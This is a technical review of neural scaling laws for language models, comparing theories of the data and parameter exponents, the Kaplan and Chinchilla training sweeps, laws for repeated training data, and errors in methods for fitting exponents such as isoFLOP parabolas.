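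Combining the last two steps gives

β = η/(2κ)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories (simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles).

| Text | Entropy exponent η | Correlation exponent κ | Predicted β | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times |

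On TinyStories, ten times the data extends the horizon about 3.7 times and cuts the reducible loss by 35 percent.

They then trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The slopes of the learning curves agreed with the predictions within the margins of error, over most of the range on TinyStories and all of it on WikiText. In a more detailed test, they measured the loss separately for each context length n. These curves differ because predictions from longer contexts start to improve only when there is enough data. When they divided D by n^(2κ) and multiplied the loss by n^η, the curves nearly coincided, as the theory requires. They also checked the theory's main assumption, that models quickly learn to use the tokens inside the horizon. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the remaining loss did fall faster than the overall learning curve.

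The prediction depends partly on trained models, because nobody can count how often every long context occurs. Instead, η comes from the losses of models trained on the largest samples. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that η describes the text itself. The rescaling also treats the entropy as if it fell toward zero rather than a positive floor, which may be one reason both values of β are well below Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28.

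The horizons in these experiments were only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first. It is still unknown whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

### Exponents that do not depend on the data

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that language models have the same exponents whatever the details of their training text. They divide the reducible loss into three parts, which come from limited training, width and depth.

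The argument about training concerns softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. When one token is almost certain, its score must be far above the others, so the model has to keep making its scores larger. Let S be their typical size. Once S is large, most of the remaining loss comes from close calls, where the top two scores are nearly tied, and the share of close calls is proportional to 1/S. The loss is then also proportional to 1/S, and its slope to 1/S². Since training changes S at a rate proportional to the slope,

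dS/dτ ∝ 1/S², so S ∝ τ^(1/3) and L − E ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, defined as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If a model sees each token once and the learning rate and batch size are constant, τ is proportional to D, so β = 1/3.

In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a one-layer network that chose among 128 outcomes. The loss fell almost exponentially when the target probabilities were nearly equal, but followed a power law with an exponent close to 1/3 when one outcome dominated. The power law holds only while the scores are large but still far below their targets. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax inside attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

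The width m is the number of dimensions in which a model represents each token. Models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and the squared overlap between two random directions is about 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports that the loss in a simple model was therefore proportional to 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequencies. When the model represented only the most frequent features, without overlap, the exponent depended on the feature frequencies, as in Hutter's theory.

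According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), most layers of a language model make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where the depth ℓ is the number of layers. The paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could have the same effect. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that this account does not explain why the layers behave alike.

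A language model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so both of these parts fall as N^(−1/3). With α and β both equal to 1/3, γ is 1/6. Halving the reducible loss would take 8 times the parameters and 8 times the data, and therefore 64 times the compute.

Liu and Gore compared this with three families of models: Pythia, Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla runs, and Farseer, a set of 404 runs from another group. In most of their fits they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients. They also let the exponents vary as a check.

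| Models | Measurements used | Exponents when free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4 models at several stages of training | training time: 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | data: 0.34 ± 0.01; width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | data: 0.349 ± 0.009; parameters: 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponents for data and training time are all close to 1/3. The evidence for the other two parts is weaker. The width exponent is two standard errors below its predicted value, and the Farseer parameter exponent is three below. Liu and Gore left out runs with too little training, reasoning that the law did not yet hold for them, and chose the cutoffs that gave the smallest uncertainties.

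They also report that the loss on the compute-optimal path follows C^(−1/6) almost perfectly. But they found the optimal points by fitting isoFLOP curves for which they had already assumed exponents of 1/3. Farseer's fit, which leaves the exponents free, gives γ = 0.161, and the two fits to Chinchilla data in the first section gave 0.154 and 0.178. All three values are close to 1/6, but this doesn't show that 1/6 is universal.

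### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether a power law in the data is necessary. They generated each sequence by walking at random on a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them, and listing the nodes visited. In their main experiment, the graph had about 8,000 nodes and 53,000 links placed at random, so a typical node had about 13 neighbors. The walk was equally likely to move to any of them. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor those of the steps followed a power law, and correlations between distant nodes decayed exponentially.

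When small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained to predict the next node, their loss still followed power laws, with an average α of 1.03 and β of 0.75. The best-fitting power law had about 24 times less squared error than the best-fitting exponential curve as data grew, and about 7 times less as parameters grew.

None of the theories above clearly accounts for the value of 0.75. Estimating each step's probability by counting would give β = 1, the variance-limited exponent, so the transformers improved more slowly than counting would. The data lacks the rare items in Hutter's theory, and looking further back doesn't help because the next node depends only on the current one. Liu and Gore's argument gives 1/3, which is far from 0.75, although it may not apply to a choice among 13 equally likely nodes. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks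 might make good solutions easier to find in training, or that power laws might develop inside the network even when the data has none.

They also simplified real language in stages. The simplest text came from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. More complex text came from one- and two-layer transformers trained on educational web pages. They then trained a new set of two-layer transformers on each kind of text.

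| Training text | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages, same training setup | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Real web pages, standard setup | 0.35 | 0.51 |

As the text became more complex, α fell sharply at first, while β changed much less. Halving the reducible loss takes twice as many parameters for bigram text and four to seven times as many for real text. With the same training setup, α was no lower for real pages than for text from the two-layer transformer, although the paper describes a steady fall in α with complexity. Real pages gave a lower α only in the last row, which used a more standard scheme for initial weights and learning rates, and larger contexts and batches. So the training setup may affect α as much as some differences between texts do.

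All of these models were small, and the fitted exponents depended on the range of sizes included in the fit. The random-graph results also required a careful search for good training settings.

### Where the predictions for β conflict

| Source of the exponent | Formula for β | Value for text | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare items (Hutter) | z/(1+z) | 0.2, if z = 0.25 | 32 times |
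| Geometry (Bahri and colleagues) | 4/d, as a minimum | 0.04, if d = 90 | up to 6 million times |
| Prediction horizon (Cagnetta and colleagues) | η/(2κ) | 0.14 to 0.19 | 42 to 136 times |
| Softmax (Liu and Gore) | 1/3 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| Measured by Hoffmann and colleagues | none | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Measured by Barkeshli and colleagues | none | 0.41 to 0.51 | 4 to 5 times |

The prediction-horizon and softmax theories conflict most sharply. To cut the reducible loss tenfold, the prediction-horizon β of 0.185 requires about 250,000 times the data, while the softmax β of 1/3 requires 1,000 times. Each theory fits the experiments chosen for its own paper, but the two sets of experiments differ in text, scale and how they treat the loss floor.

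Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are still fairly flat, and the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions become peaked, and the exponent rises to 1/3. Training on TinyStories with far more data would test this. If they are right, the slope should steepen, whereas the horizon theory predicts the same slope as long as the horizon stays shorter than the model's context. Another test would be to compare the slopes for two texts with different η and κ late in training, when only the horizon theory predicts that the slopes differ.

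### What might steepen the curve

The geometric theory implies that simpler inputs should raise β, and there is some evidence that inputs matter more than labels. Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader ones, which changed the loss but not the exponent. Adding random noise to the images of a similar dataset strongly affected the exponent.

In the horizon theory, β rises if tokens remain correlated over longer distances or if distant tokens remove more uncertainty. Halving κ would double β. Training on text selected for a lower κ could therefore steepen the curve, but the model would be learning a different kind of text, so it would not necessarily progress faster on the original task.

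Liu and Gore expect the data to change only the coefficients, but *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* presents a simple model of language in which the exponent for width depends on the Zipf distribution of tokens. The model's predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. However, its token vectors are random and fixed, while language models learn theirs.

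Experiments outside these theories don't settle what sets the exponent. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a study of machine translation in which filtering the data, adding noise and changing the architecture mostly didn't change the data exponent, though adding machine-translated text made it worse. It also lists a study of models of atomic forces in which the exponents for data, parameters and compute all depended on the architecture. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports data exponents from 0.037 to 0.105 for six particle physics classifiers trained on one task. If these exponents apply to the reducible loss, halving it takes about 140 million times the data at the lowest exponent and about 700 times at the highest.

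The theories leave some room for better architectures. Sharma and Kaplan expect an architecture to matter only if it finds a surface with fewer dimensions. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep networks to share one exponent, but they note that on some artificial data, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learn from less data than their theory suggests. In Liu and Gore's account, the depth part would fall as ℓ^−3 instead of 1/ℓ if the layers acted as successive steps of one smooth process. With the best balance of width and depth, α would then rise from 0.33 to 0.43, and halving the reducible loss would take 40 times the compute instead of 64.

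Changing the loss function can raise the exponent without improving the model. When Sharma and Kaplan measured error to the power p, α was 2p/d, so raising the error to the fourth power instead of squaring it doubled the exponent. If softmax and cross-entropy together cause slow training, as the softmax theory proposes, a different output function or loss might speed it up, but checking this would require comparing the resulting models on the same measure. Under the horizon theory, such a change would not help, because noise in the data sets the limit.

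Some methods have already steepened measured curves, but better coefficients could still bring large gains even if the exponent were fixed. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a newer training algorithm that appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. A given percentage cut in the reducible loss saves more compute when the exponent is smaller. With γ = 1/6, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 10 percent at every budget reaches any given loss with 47 percent less compute.

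## Exponents measured in training experiments

Most of these theories came after the measurements they are meant to explain. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponents they measured were usually between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory had mostly given one half or one.

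### Learning curves in four fields

For each field, they trained one or more of the best networks of the time on subsets of a large dataset, each subset about twice the size of the last. For each subset, they searched for the network size with the lowest error on held-out examples, so the curve follows the best network for each amount of data. This affects the exponent. On German-to-English translation, networks with a fixed 17 or 48 million parameters had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, but those fits included a constant because the error leveled off as the networks ran out of capacity. The curve for the best network at each step was fit without a constant and had an exponent of 0.128.

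Hestness and colleagues divided learning curves into the guessing, power-law and floor phases described earlier. Their image classifiers needed about 25 images for each of 1,000 classes to get past guessing, and only toy problems reached the floor.

Better networks lowered the curves without making them steeper. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, two older designs that read text one word at a time, had the same exponent of 0.066. Changing the training algorithm of a character-level model cut its loss by about 5 percent but barely changed the exponent. Two quite different speech recognizers shared an exponent of 0.30. The choice of error measure affected the exponent more. The same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.31 when only their first guess counted, and 0.49 when a correct answer anywhere in five guesses counted.

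### Kaplan and colleagues' three laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured one resource at a time, with the others plentiful:

- For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. The exponent was 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by 5 percent.
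- For data, they trained one large model on subsets of the text and stopped when the test loss no longer improved. The exponent was 0.095.
- For compute, they took the lowest loss that any model reached with a given amount. The exponent was 0.057, or 0.050 after they corrected for an inefficient batch size (the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments).

Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. On books, Wikipedia and other text that the models had not trained on, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell with nearly the same exponent. LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but had higher loss on later ones.

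The compute exponent does not follow from the other two. Putting 0.076 and 0.095 into γ = αβ/(α+β) gives about 0.042, and the optimal model size would grow as C^0.56. Kaplan and colleagues instead used a formula in which the loss depends on model size and the number of training steps. In that formula, the loss from too few steps shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, so a few extra steps keep it small. Reaching a given loss with the least compute then means training a large model and stopping while its loss is still about 10 percent above the value it would reach with full training. They therefore recommended that model size grow as C^0.73.

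Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws eventually contradict one another. If data grows only as C^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03 under the data law, but it falls as C^−0.05 under the compute law. The two curves cross at about 10^24 FLOP, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the first three figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They concluded that the laws must fail at or before this point, and conjectured that 1.7 nats might be roughly the irreducible loss of their text.

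### The Chinchilla sweep

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues also scheduled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each length of run.

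The published values of α and β came from one of three methods of analysis. All three gave similar results, with the optimal model size growing as C^0.46 to C^0.50. One of them also gave near-equal growth of model size and data on two other datasets, one of web pages and one of computer code. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues showed that α and β are less certain than this agreement suggests.

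Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice by training Chinchilla, which did better than Gopher on 51 of 57 MMLU subjects and 58 of 62 BIG-bench tasks. That supports training smaller models on more text, but they had only these two comparable large-scale runs, too few to determine an exponent. They also found that the optimal model size grew more slowly at the largest budgets in the sweep. A power law has a fixed exponent, so their fit may still overestimate the best size for very large budgets.

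### Why the two sweeps gave different advice

With 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues' rule makes the model about 155 times larger, while growing the model and its training data in equal proportion makes it about 32 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate schedule. Developers usually raise the learning rate over the first steps and then lower it gradually until the end of training (the decay). Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, with a decay lasting about 130 billion tokens, and recorded losses along the way. A model partway through its decay has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so these measurements overstated the loss that short runs could reach.

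Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs, using models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They started with settings close to Kaplan and colleagues' and changed them in stages.

| Settings | Growth of optimal size, OpenWebText2 | Growth of optimal size, RefinedWeb |
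|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | C^0.86 | C^0.84 |
| Output layer included in the compute count | C^0.70 | C^0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | C^0.60 | C^0.60 |
| Decay matched to the length of each run | C^0.57 | C^0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each size, no decay | C^0.52 | C^0.50 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because they lack the batch-size correction that lowered Kaplan and colleagues' figure from 0.88 to 0.73. With a similar correction, Porian and colleagues got 0.72.

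The largest change came from counting the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left out parameters tied to the vocabulary because this made models of different depths fall on one curve. But these parameters make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a two-layer network of width 128 has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million tied to the vocabulary. A 48-layer network of width 1,600 has about 1,475 million in its layers and 80 million tied to the vocabulary. The second network is 3,750 times as large as the first by Kaplan and colleagues' count, but only 228 times as large when all parameters are counted.

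If the training data also grows 228-fold between these two networks, model size grows as C^0.5 when all parameters are counted. It grows as C^0.6 when the vocabulary parameters are left out of both model size and compute. Pearce and Song attributed much of the discrepancy to leaving these parameters out and to using small models, where the omission matters most. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy with two-layer transformers by including or excluding the vocabulary parameters.

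Warmup accounts for another part. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At small budgets, the best run was often shorter than that or only slightly longer. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to get through the warmup, so the optimal number of tokens rose slowly with the budget. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

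Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, which was Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation for the gap, changed the exponent by only about 0.03. The experiment in the last row of the table used no decay, and its exponent still agrees with Chinchilla's. Tuning each model size separately, above all the batch size, closed the remaining gap. Before that tuning, each batch held about half a million tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

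These corrections also affect how steeply the loss falls with compute. The shorter warmup and the tuning lowered the loss considerably at small budgets but only slightly at large ones, so a sweep with poorly tuned small models overstates the benefit of scaling. Learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially at large budgets too, so it is worth using even though the optimal split hardly depends on it.

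### Exponents by domain

Most newer studies fit a floor. For example, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fit the Chinchilla formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a collection of web pages. The fit required α and β to be equal and gave 0.353 for both, with a floor of about 1.87.

The table compares the main fits. For fits without a floor, the last column refers to halving the whole loss or error, which may be impossible.

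| Data | Source | Exponent | Floor in the fit? | Increase needed for a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, error per token | Hestness and colleagues | data 0.128 | no | 225 times |
| Text, word by word | Hestness and colleagues | data 0.066 | no | about 39,000 times |
| Text, character by character | Hestness and colleagues | data 0.094 | no | about 1,600 times |
| Images, one guess | Hestness and colleagues | data 0.309 | no | 9 times |
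| Images, five guesses | Hestness and colleagues | data 0.488 | no | 4 times |
| Speech, error per character | Hestness and colleagues | data 0.299 | no | 10 times |
| Text (WebText2) | Kaplan and colleagues | parameters 0.076 | no | about 9,100 times |
| Text (WebText2) | Kaplan and colleagues | data 0.095 | no | about 1,500 times |
| Text (WebText2) | Kaplan and colleagues | compute 0.050 | no | about 1,000,000 times |
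| Text (MassiveText) | Hoffmann and colleagues | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | yes | 7.7 and 12 times |
| Text (C4) | Muennighoff and colleagues | α = β = 0.353 | yes | 7 times each |
| Text (Farseer runs) | Liu and Gore | α = 0.30, β = 0.35 | yes | 10 and 7 times |

For text, every exponent fitted without a floor is below 0.1, and every α or β fitted with one is at least 0.28. The studies differ in other ways, but the floor could account for much of the gap. If the true data exponent of the word-level models were 0.28, a fit without a floor would give 0.066 when a little under a quarter of their loss was reducible. Images and speech have exponents near 0.3 even without a floor, probably because their error rates can fall close to zero, whereas a large part of text is always unpredictable. So the table doesn't show that language is much harder to learn from data than images are.

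*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) describes the Farseer runs as the largest open set at modern scale from a single training recipe. The Farseer paper fits them with a formula whose exponents vary with model size. If that formula is right, a single β for a whole family of models is only an average, and its value depends on which sizes the sweep includes.

Delphi, a 2026 suite of models from the open research project Marin, covers training budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, with data that mixes web pages, code and mathematical text. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the models, describes the suite. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Its ratio of 24 tokens per parameter is close to Chinchilla's 20, despite four years of changes in data and training methods. Its final loss was within 0.2 percent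 of the value predicted in advance.

### When parameters and data differ in value

Many recent studies report only how the optimal model size N and amount of data D grow with compute. Dividing the growth exponent for N by the one for D gives the ratio of β to α. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects such results from more than a dozen studies.

For text, the ratio β/α is usually fairly close to one but varies by dataset. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, got 0.82, 1.10 and 1.37 on three text datasets. Models that combine text with images or sound tend to need more data relative to their size. In one multimodal model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, α is just under twice β, so ten times the compute calls for about 2.3 times the parameters and 4.5 times the data. Another study fitted language and vision separately and got ratios of 0.89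 for language and 0.59 for vision.

The collection's widest gap between α and β is in the opposite direction, for a protein model that learns to fill in hidden parts of a sequence. Its β is 3.4 times α, so ten times the compute calls for six times the parameters and only 1.7 times the data. In the same study, the ratio is 1.4 for a protein model that predicts the next element. The training task can therefore affect this ratio as much as the kind of data does.

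These ratios are rough. If C ≈ 6ND, the growth exponents for parameters and data should add up to one, but in the multimodal studies the sum ranges from 0.95 to 1.10. The ratios also don't determine how fast the loss falls. Loss exponents of 0.4 and 0.2 have the same ratio as 0.2 and 0.1, but halving the reducible loss takes about 180 times the compute in the first case and 33,000 times in the second.

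Two kinds of model can have the same scaling exponents and still need different amounts of data. Diffusion language models generate text by refining many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits a curve with a floor and finds that N and D both grow as C^0.50, much as they do for ordinary models. Yet at a given budget, the best diffusion model is smaller than Chinchilla's rule suggests and uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. The exponents don't capture this difference because it comes from the coefficients A and B.

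### When unique text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues' models never saw the same text twice, so their D counts only fresh tokens. Developers who run short of text can make several passes over what they have. Muennighoff and colleagues described the diminishing value of this by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. At first, each extra pass is worth almost as much as fresh text. With an illustrative R* of 15, three extra passes are worth 2.7 times the original text, and extra passes can never be worth more than 15 times the original text in total. Muennighoff and colleagues treated a model's excess parameters the same way, with diminishing value.

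Under this formula, repeating the data more can stop helping but can never make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, object that real models eventually overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text and getting worse on new text. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes over the data.

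They first fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to the single-pass runs. They then used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and took the excess loss as the cost of repetition. This cost grew faster than the number of extra passes, and was higher for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest law adds one term for it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U, where D = U(1 + R)

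Repeated tokens count in full toward D, but each extra pass adds a penalty of P × N/U. Each further pass helps less but adds the same penalty, so the loss eventually rises. A version with four fitted constants lets the penalty grow faster than R, as it does in the measurements, and fits them almost perfectly.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this version by training the model that each law predicted would be best for 500 million unique tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

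| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (e^L, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, ignoring repetition | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' four-constant law | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The first and last rows differ by 0.14 nats, with the same text and compute. The larger model also did best on average across 19 language tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised using smaller models and more passes over the text. Lovelace and colleagues attribute that advice to a choice in that group's analysis.

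The penalty depends on the training recipe as well as the text. Lovelace and colleagues cut P by about 70 percent by using ten times the standard strength of weight decay, a method that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorization. A limit on useful passes measured with one recipe may therefore be too strict for another.

Bryant and Liu propose a more general law. It has an upper limit, L₀, which is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, L₀ is ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. With a, b, c, r and s as fitted constants alongside α and β,

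L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^r/U^s

When h is small and text is plentiful, this is nearly the Chinchilla formula. The last term of h accounts for overfitting. Unlike Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, it doesn't depend on the number of passes, because Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss reached during training, while Lovelace and colleagues use the final loss. Extra passes can't hurt a developer who keeps the best version of a model, but choosing too large a model still can.

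Bryant and Liu fitted their law to five published sets of language-model runs and four experiments of their own, then used it to predict held-out runs with more compute or more data. The law had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. However, only one of the published sets includes repeated text. Under the law, the loss also returns all the way to L₀ as the model becomes infinitely large. Bahri and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise, since the loss of very wide networks settled toward a limit as width grew. The law may therefore exaggerate the harm from models much larger than those in the fit.

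In both laws, a fixed stock of text still sets a second floor on the loss, above E. More unique text lowers that floor, and stronger weight decay reduces the harm from repeating text. Bryant and Liu's law can also be used to price new data. As data becomes more expensive relative to compute, the cheapest way to reach a given loss shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes over them.

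## How exponents are estimated from training runs

Researchers estimate an exponent from a training sweep, a set of runs in which models of several sizes are trained on different amounts of data. They then fit a formula to the losses. The estimate depends on the formula, the fitting method and which runs are included, so two groups can get different exponents from the same sweep.

### Fitting a straight line

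The simplest method is to plot the loss against a resource x on logarithmic axes, draw the best straight line and take its slope. Leaving out the floor makes this slope too shallow. For a loss of L = E + A x^−α, differentiating ln L with respect to ln x shows by how much:

slope = −αA x^−α / (E + A x^−α) = −α(L − E)/L

The reducible share of the loss, (L − E)/L, shrinks as x grows, so the curve gets flatter from left to right.

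For example, with unlimited data, the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues is L = E + A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters, A = 406.4, α = 0.34 and E = 1.69. The loss is 2.46 at 100 million parameters and 1.85 at 10 billion, and the slope on log-log axes flattens from −0.107 to −0.030 between them. A straight line through the two points on those axes gives an exponent of 0.062, less than a fifth of the true value of 0.34. Extended to a trillion parameters, the line predicts a loss of 1.39, which is below the floor of 1.69, while the formula gives 1.72.

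Barkeshli and colleagues warn that fitting a power law without a floor can underestimate the exponent by more than a factor of two. When they added a floor to Michaud and colleagues' fit for the six Pythia models, the exponent nearly doubled and the mean squared error fell almost tenfold.

Fitting the floor and the exponent together is safer than subtracting the floor first and then fitting a line, which requires a very accurate value for E. In the example above, setting E too low by 0.05 nats gives an exponent of 0.30, and setting it too high by the same amount gives 0.41.

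Taking logarithms also changes how much each error counts in the fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that many used logarithms to convert the formula to a straight line. The paper generally advises against this because the conversion exaggerates errors at small values.

### Chinchilla's three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to work out how a compute budget should be split between N and D:

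1. **Envelope of training curves.** They trained each model size four times, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths covered a 16-fold range, and plotted the loss against the compute spent so far. At each of 1,500 compute values, they noted which run had the lowest loss, along with its N and D. They then fitted power laws to these values.
2. **IsoFLOP parabolas.** They chose nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. A larger model gets fewer tokens, so the final loss first falls and then rises with size. They fitted a parabola to each of these isoFLOP curves, with ln N on the horizontal axis, and took its lowest point as the optimal size. A power law through the nine optimal sizes gave the growth exponent.
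3. **Direct fit.** They fitted all five constants in L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses at once.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" chose the constants in its direct fit by minimizing a Huber loss on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. A Huber loss squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs can't dominate the fit. The threshold between small and large was 0.001, or about a 0.1 percent difference in loss. With a higher threshold, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly.

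The search adjusts the constants step by step until no small change improves the fit. It can stop at a mediocre fit when a better one exists, so it was run from 4,500 different starting combinations of constants and the best result was kept. Even so, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found in *Ambiguous Fits* that a similar search on four published sweeps left the fitting error 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. They also found that fits with almost equal errors can give very different forecasts.

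| Method | Growth of optimal size | Tokens for a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | C^0.50 | 21 trillion |
| Parabolas | C^0.49 | 27 trillion |
| Direct fit | C^0.46 | 94 trillion |

The growth exponents look similar, but the recommended amounts of data differ more than fourfold at a trillion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues later found that the direct fit's results differed from those of the other methods because its search stopped too early and the published constants were rounded.

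The envelope and parabola methods give only the ratio of β to α. To find how fast the loss falls, researchers must either use the direct fit or fit a separate curve, with its own floor, to the lowest loss at each budget.

### Errors in the parabola method

Parabolas are popular because they are easy to fit, and Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and other organizations have used them. Czech and colleagues tested the method on noise-free losses calculated from the Chinchilla formula, so they knew the correct answer. They used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 15 model sizes at each. The method worked perfectly when α and β were equal and the model sizes were centered on the optimum, but it gave the wrong optimal size when α and β differed, even without noise.

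The error arises because an isoFLOP curve isn't really a parabola. Let w be ln(N/N_opt), where N_opt is the optimal size. At a fixed budget, D is proportional to 1/N, and the reducible loss is proportional to

β e^(−αw) + α e^(βw)

If α = β, the loss curve and the fitted parabola are both symmetric around w = 0. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster toward small models, and the minimum of the best-fitting parabola falls at too large a model size. When the sizes range from 1/m to m times the optimum, the error in ln N is roughly (α − β)(ln m)²/10. For α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and m = 16, the estimated optimal size is about 5 percent too large.

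This error multiplies the estimate of N by the same factor at every budget, so the growth exponent is correct but the constant multiplying the power law is wrong. In the simulations with Chinchilla's exponents, extrapolating to 10^24 FLOP underestimated the number of tokens by 5.1 percent when model sizes ranged 16-fold in either direction, but by only 0.3 percent when they ranged twofold. With α three times β, the error for the wider range was 23 percent.

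Training runs cause further errors when their model sizes aren't centered on the optimal size, even if α and β are equal. Researchers don't know the optimal size in advance, so they have to guess it. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the growth exponent is again right but the constant is wrong. If the guess gets worse as the budget grows, the growth exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. A wider range of sizes reduces the error from a constant offset but increases the error from unequal exponents, so no single width is best for both. When Czech and colleagues combined these problems, the error in the number of tokens reached 35 percent. They saw signs of off-center runs in the isoFLOP curves published for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models.

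To estimate what this costs in practice, they read losses off a chart in Meta's Llama 3 paper. Parabolas fitted to those losses reproduced Meta's published growth exponent for training tokens, 0.537. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the budget for the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit to the same data. According to the direct fit, the optimal split between model size and tokens would have reached the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute. They estimated the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

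The wasted compute is small relative to the error in model size because the loss changes little near the optimum. If the parameter count N is off by a factor m, the wasted share of compute is about (α + β)(ln m)²/2. With Chinchilla's exponents, a factor of 1.6 wastes about 7 percent.
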